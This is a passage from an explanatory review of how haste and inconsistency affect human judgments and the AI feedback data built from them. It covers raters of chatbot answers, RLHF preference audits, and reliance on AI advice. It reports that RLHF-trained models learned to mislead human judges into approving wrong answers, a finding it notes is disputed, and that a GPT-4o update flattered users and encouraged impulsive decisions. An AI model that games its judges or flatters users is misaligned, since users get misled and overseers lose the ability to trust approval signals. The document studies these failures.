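Extra time could also help people remove influences on their judgments that they would reject if they noticed them. Philosophers should be unusually good at this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy, most of them PhDs, with 921 academics from other fields.

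Participants rated two trolley cases in random order, then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants saw the same programs described by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

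Half of the participants were told to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and asking themselves how they would respond if it were described differently. They had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. The order of the cases and the wording of the programs influenced these participants as much as the others. The philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Neither familiarity with the problems, self-reported expertise, nor a stable prior opinion reduced these effects.

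Schwitzgebel and Cushman made people pause for only fifteen seconds and did not hurry the comparison group. Their experiment therefore tests whether a compulsory pause improves on people's ordinary care, and a deadline might still make both effects worse. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that irrelevant influences only give people an initial leaning, which further thought should help them overcome. Since reflection left the effects intact, the influences seem more likely to change the evidence people reason from. The word "die", for example, may bring different considerations to mind, and further thought then builds on them.

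### Predicting slow answers from quick ones

If quick answers predict considered ones well enough, developers could collect many cheap judgments and only a few expensive ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, built a dataset to test this. More than 800 people, in the main experiment volunteers who wanted to improve their judgment, gave about 25,000 probability estimates on two kinds of question:

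- Estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise their answer, and then another 180. They could not look anything up.
- Statements by US politicians and journalists, which people judged true or false. The three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

Many quick answers were close to 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other with more time. Confident quick answers were less likely to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

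Evans and colleagues then trained several models to predict the slow answers, hiding some of those answers during training to imitate a cheaper dataset. They scored each model by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probability. The table gives the results for one of the two best models.

| Training data | Error, estimation questions | Error, political statements |
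|---|---|---|
| All slow answers available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Slow answers for about 3% of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| No model, always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The model kept about 60% of its advantage over a constant guess on the estimation questions when it had only 3% of the slow answers. For political statements, the advantage was small to begin with. Most of the error remained in both cases, so these predictions could not have replaced slow judgments.

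The test only partly tested whether a person's quick answer predicts their slow one. To keep training and test data apart, the researchers removed 80% of the matching quick answers, so the model usually had to rely on other people's answers. The model in the table also ignored who was answering and what the question was about.

Evans and colleagues call their dataset seriously limited because quick and slow answers were too similar, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for a model to learn which ones are difficult. People could also stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. They were revising an estimate they had already entered, and a tendency to repeat it may have made the two sets of answers look more alike.

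Both tasks concern facts. The researchers also asked machine learning experts how useful particular papers were for the experts' own research. This task is closer to rating a chatbot's answer, but too few people took part for the researchers to use the results.

### Rating AI answers again after using them

People who rate a chatbot's answer immediately have usually not yet acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose asking them again later, and built a browser extension called BITE to do so. When someone finishes a conversation about a topic such as travel or homework, the extension prompts them to rate the conversation on several five-point scales. It then checks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. Such an email suggests the person may have acted on the advice, so the extension shows them the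 conversation again and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | > 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
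| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | > 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

More than half of the trust ratings changed, and four out of five of those changes were downward. On every quality, more people lowered their ratings than raised them. If this held up in a larger study, immediate ratings would be biased in favor of the AI's answers.

The p-values show that little data supports this. All 29 changes in clarity were decreases, which would be very strong evidence if they were independent, but p is 0.068. The researchers' test, in its usual approximation, gives that value when only four people's averages change and all four fall. The test therefore probably compared participants' averages, and a few people may account for most of the changes. With five qualities tested, there is also about a 20% chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck.

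The second question may also have encouraged changes. Asking people whether they would now rate something differently encourages them to find fault, which is the opposite of the pull towards consistency. One participant reported that the repeated surveys had made them more critical of flattering answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning the outcome, that one should have seen it coming.

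The participants did not rush their first ratings, and they mostly explained their changes by what they had learned since. One had relied completely on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, until a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another raised a rating after reading several research papers on the topic. More time with the original answer might not have changed either rating, because the answer did not contain the facts they learned later.

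### Whether slower means more considered

People who trust slow judgments more can point to cases like the repealed policy, or to hurried readers who miss that the injured man in the lifeboat will die anyway. Beucler (2025) studies a simple example in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" without noticing that Noah built it, not Moses. If haste mainly causes oversights of this kind, more time should bring people closer to judgments they would stand by.

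In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that people rarely change their moral judgments by thinking longer. He argued that people usually reach these judgments by intuition and then look for reasons to support them, so more time would produce better arguments for the same judgment. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a new view, but thought this was rare when they reason alone and more common when somebody else challenges them.

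A different objection is that intuition can be skilled. De Neys describes an experiment in which people had to say whether calculations such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. One shortcut is to answer "no" whenever all the numbers are even. On problems where the shortcut works, people with less capacity for demanding reasoning did better than people with more, who tended to work through the steps and make mistakes. But the shortcut fails for (10 − 4) / 4, which does leave a remainder, so a quick answer of this kind is reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the ones that formed the habit.

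The two-response results, including the 84% rate of agreement between first and final answers, fit all three views. People may keep their first answer because it was already sound, because they spent the extra time defending it, or because the case contained no hidden facts for them to find.

The experiments with philosophers give Haidt some support. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who judged the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to treat the two as morally equivalent. The order also influenced whether philosophers later endorsed the general principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The philosophers seemed to base their principles on verdicts that an arbitrary order had influenced. The pattern was not the same for every principle or for the other academics, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman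 call the evidence tentative.

Other results count against the strong version of his claim. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three experiments in which some participants had to think about reasons for their answers and others had to rely on intuition. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the experiments included 165, 249 and 503 people, and in all three, those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms. If reasoning only defended the first reaction, the two groups should have answered the same way. Still, people who expect to need reasons may choose the answer that is easiest to justify, which may not be the one they believe in.

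The direction of this effect is also disputed. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) instead links reasoning to concern for the greater good. De Neys warns that neither result could show which answer is right, since answers reached by deliberation are not automatically correct. Evans and colleagues could check answers to factual questions against the truth, and they found slow answers somewhat better. Moral questions allow no such check, so an experiment can establish at most which answer people stand by. A fairer test than any of these would be to show participants both of their answers some weeks later and ask them to choose, without revealing which one they had given in a hurry.

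People may have some sense of which quick answers need more thought. Evans and colleagues found that people were most likely to change the quick answers they were unsure of, and Białek and De Neys found that people under cognitive load still felt less sure about the harder dilemmas. A developer could ask raters how confident they are and return the doubtful cases to them. Confidence would be a weak signal for any single answer, because the drop in Białek and De Neys's study was less than half the typical spread between people's confidence ratings. It would also miss some biases, because the philosophers who reported stable opinions were as susceptible to order and wording as everyone else.

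## What audits of human feedback data show

Most experiments on hurried judgment use invented dilemmas or games with small stakes. Researchers have also examined the kind of ratings that developers use to train AI. They timed the raters, recorded what they read, and checked whether each rater gave similar scores to similar answers.

### How long raters take and what they read

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators as they read conversations of three to five turns and chose the more helpful of two short chatbot replies or, in a separate task, the more harmless. The average judgment took 57 seconds for helpfulness and 56 for harmlessness, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had decided, which took another 275 seconds on average for helpfulness and 309 for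 harmlessness, about five times as long as the judgments.

That gap does not show that the annotators rushed, because people often need longer to explain a preference than to form it. On Rawls's account, a considered judgment also needs no stated reasons. He et al. wanted to predict each annotator's choices, so they did not test whether explaining a choice changed anyone's mind.

The explanations contained information that the labels lacked. Language models given a few of an annotator's past choices correctly predicted 50.1% of her other choices on helpfulness and 48.9% on harmlessness. With her explanations added, they predicted 53.7% and 50.5%. Adding records of her clicks, scrolling and pauses instead of her explanations lowered the figures to 49.2% and 45.7%, which is one more reason to be cautious about using response times as training data.

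He and colleagues also let annotators say that neither reply was better. The annotators chose that option in 31% of the helpfulness judgments and 44% of the harmlessness judgments. Many preference datasets offer only two options, so a rater who sees no difference still has to record a preference.

Longer texts take longer to compare. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. The fastest had a median time of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418 seconds. The researchers worried about one unusually quick rater but kept that person's data, because the pace was steady and leaving the data out changed the main result about as much as leaving out data from some much slower raters.

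A rater can spend a minute on a pair and still miss much of the text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. They recruited 300 people online to compare ten pairs of chatbot replies each, which gave three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs. The mouse recordings show that people often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped about 22 words on average in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end.

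Raters can sensibly stop reading a reply early, because one that starts with nonsense rarely improves. But a rater who stops early will miss a mistake in the last paragraph.

Raters who agreed with each other had looked at 58% of the words, and raters who disagreed had looked at 57%, so disagreement was not linked to reading less. (Readers normally skip many short words, so nobody would reach 100%.) This is only mildly reassuring, because three raters who all skip the ending may well agree with one another and miss the same mistake.

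In 54% of the trials, people reread part of the text, most often the reply they went on to choose. Agreement was low overall, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was somewhat more common among people who reread, but less common among those who went back and forth between the two replies.

### One person's scores for similar prompts

Differences in what people want from a chatbot may explain why two people disagree, but not why one person gives the same answer two very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

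Few raters in these datasets saw exactly the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for near-repeats:

1. A small language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar vectors.
2. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.
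3. They kept pairs that the same person had rated if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated identical prompts.
4. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

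Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the prompts were nearly all identical, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores. The paper's appendix reports a much higher figure for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) inconsistent. This larger set probably includes many cases in which one person scored several different answers to the same prompt, which is what a rater is supposed to do.

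The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. About two thirds of the 240 inconsistent cases come from these four pairs. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they give a better estimate of how often wording alone changed a score. In those pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

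Wording produced both noise and bias. One of the three pairs was a request for a way to reverse-engineer software, worded two ways. Although 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, their differences almost cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. Another pair was a request for a way to push a nuclear reactor beyond its limits by disabling its safety systems. The version that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80 and the version that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 65, a gap that more raters would not remove.

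### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types by what produced them. They applied the scheme to 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person gave the same answer by the same model scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers because someone asked | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
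| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

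The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were nearly unrelated to the answers they had given months earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Later survey researchers found that offering "I don't know" as an option changed the results sharply. The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychologists such as Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people rarely have a complete ranking of options in mind. He argued that they build a preference when asked, so the answer depends on what they happen to notice. A person may see the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced one day and evasive the next.

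Extra time would probably affect these types differently. Someone with a constructed preference might notice that the reply is both balanced and evasive, and decide which matters more. Someone who misread the item would benefit if they used the time to reread it. Extra time would do little for someone with a non-attitude, such as a person with no view on a greeting, because they have no preference to discover by thinking longer.

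The counts in the table are rough. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case largely by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable view about that kind of content. They assumed that nobody has one about greetings, so they counted all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the table does not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They do not claim that most ratings are meaningless, and they expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another.

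### Why inconsistent raters looked permissive

The most consequential finding is from PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. If that is right, inconsistent raters make safety data more permissive as well as noisier.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency here by sorting the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating a ratio for each rater and theme:

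$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The ratio is near 0 when a person scores everything in a theme alike, and near 1 when their scores within the theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores would. Most raters had average ratios below 1, so their scores within a theme varied less than chance would predict. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65).

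The researchers interpret this as a sign that people with firm standards are stricter. They did not test why the two go together, and the way the ratio is calculated may partly explain it. Suppose two people rate six harmless prompts about cooking and six prompts about privacy. Three of the privacy prompts ask for a stranger's records, and three ask how to protect one's own. Anna scores all the privacy prompts 100 and the cooking prompts 0, so her ratio for privacy is 0 and her average score is 50. Ben scores only the three requests for a stranger's records 100 and everything else 0, so his ratio for privacy is about 1.5 and his average is 25. Ben counts as inconsistent and permissive, even though he drew a sensible distinction and would score the prompts the same way again.

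Careless answers could also lower the average harm score. If most prompts deserve a high score, people who answer at random will look lenient because their scores will average near the middle of the scale.

To test whether inconsistent raters affect the outcome, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting scores above 50 as a yes. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

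In either case, the choice of raters changed many safety labels, but the new labels were not necessarily better. Dropping half of the raters by this measure removes people like Ben, much as dropping slow answers from the cooperation experiments removed people who tended to give less. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

### Noise models and inattention

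Developers can try to handle inconsistent raters by extending the Bradley-Terry model with a separate error rate for each rater and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that the four types need different remedies. For instance, a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite the instructions if people misunderstand the task. The researchers add that a standard noise model assumes errors in both directions, whereas the errors they found lean towards permissive ratings.

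The argument about remedies is the stronger of the two. A developer can easily add a term to a model for how lenient each rater is. But whether to correct for that leniency depends on whether the rater is careless or has different values, and the model can't identify which is true.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistencies, which persist among people who passed attention checks and depend on the wording and the kind of content. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so there was no obvious group of bad raters to exclude.

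This reply rules out raters who ignored the task, but not raters who skimmed. An attention check usually catches someone who reads nothing, but de Langis and colleagues found that ordinary raters read most of a response and skip the end. Inattentive raters would also be expected to be careless about content that hardly matters, and 25 of the 44 repeated cases involved greetings, thanks, simple facts or similar content. Inattention explains the reactor prompts less well, unless people skimmed both and reacted to the word "alarms".

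### Asking the same question again

A retest avoids having to decide which prompts are similar enough to compare. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) they had first marked "much better", but only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had marked "slightly better".

One would expect this pattern if people know roughly how strong their preferences are. With so few comparisons, though, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Moving to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some people who didn't repeat a choice had only weakened it. People failed to repeat even strong preferences about a quarter of the time, though they were judging answers to their own questions and had no deadline.

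Other judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, no rating moved by more than one point. Two random ratings would be that close about half the time. Judging whether two texts are alike may leave less room for different standards than judging which is better, so developers can't assume that retest results for one task apply to another.

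### Speed and agreement

These audits show that many ratings are unstable, but none of them varied how much time people had, so they do not show that haste caused the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to check unusually fast answers, but did not test whether time pressure contributed to the inconsistencies.

The correlations between speed and quality point in different directions:

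- de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Close comparisons may cause both slow reading and disagreement, as the drift-diffusion model would predict.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes ratings that took 150 seconds on average. Large disagreements often involved either very short times, with the same score for several responses, or times above 1,000 seconds, when the rater may have lost concentration.
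- Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found no meaningful link between speed and agreement when three native speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa.

The Setswana tweets do suggest a problem with repetition. Agreement, on a similar scale from chance to perfect, fell by more than 0.32 over eight batches. Two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they work without thinking. The best predictor of agreement was whether people labelled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Agreement as high as 0.98 could mean they were working together, so it may not show what each would have decided alone.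 Labelling speed would not have revealed the decline, so it is a poor warning sign for fatigue.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) comes closer to an experiment on time because it changed how raters worked. Raters saw one, two, three or four machine translations of the same text at once. They spent less time on each translation when they saw at least two, and their ratings were most stable and disagreed least when they saw three. They could probably save time by reading the original only once, and seeing several translations together made differences easier to spot. So less time per item can go with better judgments if the interface removes unnecessary work. This doesn't show that the raters would do as well if a timer cut them off.

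To isolate the effect of haste, a developer could vary deadlines and also randomly assign raters to be paid by the item or by the hour. A rater paid a fixed amount per item has a reason to hurry even without a deadline. The raters in de Langis and colleagues' study, for example, received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, however long they took.

### How training amplifies judges' errors

A mistaken label can do more harm once a system trains on it, because a system that learns to win its judges' approval also learns to produce whatever errors they approve.

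Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 40% are obviously wrong. Judges approve 80% of both the correct answers and the convincing errors, and 10% of the obvious errors. The developer keeps only the approved answers, trains the system to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in that approved set, and then repeats the process.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
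|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 77% | 82.5% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 15% | 16.5% |
| Obvious errors | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| Chance that judges approve a wrong answer | 24% | 57% | 76% |

Training has greatly improved the system by removing the errors that the judges were good at catching. The judges have not become any worse, but most of the remaining errors are ones they can't see. They approve convincing errors as readily as correct answers, so one answer in six would stay wrong however long training continued.

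More time would let training remove the convincing errors too if the judges missed them only because they were in a hurry, but it would make no difference if the judges lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. In one task, 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's answer and its argument. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues compared the judgments with answers that other people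 had checked without a time limit.

| Task and source of the training reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on ratings made without a time limit | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on users' votes on a public website | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

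RLHF barely increased how often the models' answers were correct, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, judges did worse than chance after RLHF. They put at least as much effort into judging the trained models, using the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540.

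The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, too long for anyone to read carefully in the three minutes allowed. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so the experiment does not show how many of the errors people would have caught with more time. The error rate rose most with a reward model trained on ratings that people had made without a time limit, so the effect did not depend on rushed labels, though the people judging the result were rushed.

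Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers rather than imitations of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the gap between approval and correctness caused the problem.

The size of the effect is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report bugs in the original study's code that, they argue, made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for the models to exploit the reward. When they fixed these bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that this is only partial evidence, but they consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions by themselves. Their criticism doesn't affect the reasoning about convincing errors, which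 applies to any training that rewards approval, but it does mean that the percentages in the table are not a good guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A well-known case involves quick ratings by ChatGPT users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and started withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

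OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

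Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. These results were good, but some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. Its standard tests did not measure sycophancy, so they did not detect the problem.

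As in the worked example, if many users like answers that agree with them, training on their clicks produces more agreement. A small study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues is consistent with this pattern. When people rated conversations again after a day or two, their trust fell more often than it rose.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about haste. OpenAI gave its explanation as an early assessment, made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Users had no deadline and chose when to click and how long to think. They might have given a flattering answer a thumbs-up even after ten minutes of thought, if they enjoyed it and saw nothing wrong with it. The expert testers had more time with the model, but they also knew what behaviour OpenAI wanted, so their doubts may have come from their training rather than the extra time.

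Users also judge different things from paid raters, a distinction Chandna and colleagues consider important. A paid rater compares answers to someone else's question, often with written guidelines, while a user clicks a button during their own conversation and may be reacting to how the answer made them feel. Even if the same users had taken longer, their ratings might not have resembled those of the expert testers. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

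## Experiments on following AI advice under time limits

A rater compares finished AI answers, but a doctor or a border guard may have to decide with an AI's recommendation already on the screen. Following the recommendation saves time, which could lead hurried people to follow it more often, even when it is wrong. Time limits increased reliance on advice in some experiments but not in others. The effect seems to depend on which step of the decision the limit cuts short.

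### How researchers measure reliance

In the most informative design, a person answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

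Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20%, 1 if she had adopted the AI's estimate, and −0.5 if she had moved away from it to 10%.

Giving advice a high weight can be the right choice. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less, about 0.3 on average.

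When the answers are categories, such as "same person" or "different person", researchers count how often people switch to the advice, or they measure overreliance, which is how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice.

Accuracy is no substitute for these measures. Suppose a person follows the AI in a share $f$ of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the AI is right with probability $r$ and the person with probability $h$, then

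$$\text{accuracy} = f r + (1-f) h$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person's own judgment is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 65% when hurried. If hurrying also makes the person follow the AI in 80% of cases instead of 50%, the final answers are 85% accurate with or without the time limit. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the time limit had changed nothing. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the time limit would lower accuracy from 70% to 61%.

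### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images. Most of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

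With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI also seems to have led them into new mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the share of tumor cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Experts switched from wrong to right in agreement with the AI in only 29. Some of these experts might have switched on a second look even without the AI.

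Time pressure did not make this kind of automation bias more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and the same number without it. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

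The evidence on reliance is somewhat stronger. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). These figures come from a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

The variant doesn't take into account the direction of the change, so it also counts random changes as reliance. Suppose the pathologist who first said 20% ignores the AI's 40%, but her second estimate is 5 points higher or lower by chance. Her score would average 0.21, or 0.38 if the second estimate were 10 points higher or lower. Hurried estimates were less accurate and probably varied more, which could account for some of the increase. Having some experts judge the images twice without the AI would have shown how much.

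Even a real increase of this size could be sensible. People should give advice more weight when their own judgment gets worse, and for independent errors the best weight is

$$\frac{(\text{own error})^2}{(\text{own error})^2 + (\text{AI's error})^2}$$

If the AI was about as accurate as the unhurried experts, the best weight to put on its estimate would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56 when the countdown made the experts less accurate. The observed increase is almost the same. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, so this result does not show that they chose well case by case.

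Experts relied on the AI less when they had more experience or had been confident in their first estimate, and more when they felt confident in the estimate they made with its help.

### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

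The first experiment had no time limit. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. When people consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time, so people can accept bad advice even without time pressure.

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the others had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles.

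| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct when the chatbot was available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Accuracy, shown in the first two rows, fell by 13 or 14 points. Reliance, shown in the other three, did not rise on any measure, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to.

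Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was set to be wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under time pressure. Greater reliance on the chatbot doesn't explain the drop, because people followed its wrong advice slightly less often under time pressure. Anyone who rejected the advice still had to solve the puzzle, and had less time to do it. Shaw and Nave also counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of the drop may come from people who ran out of time.

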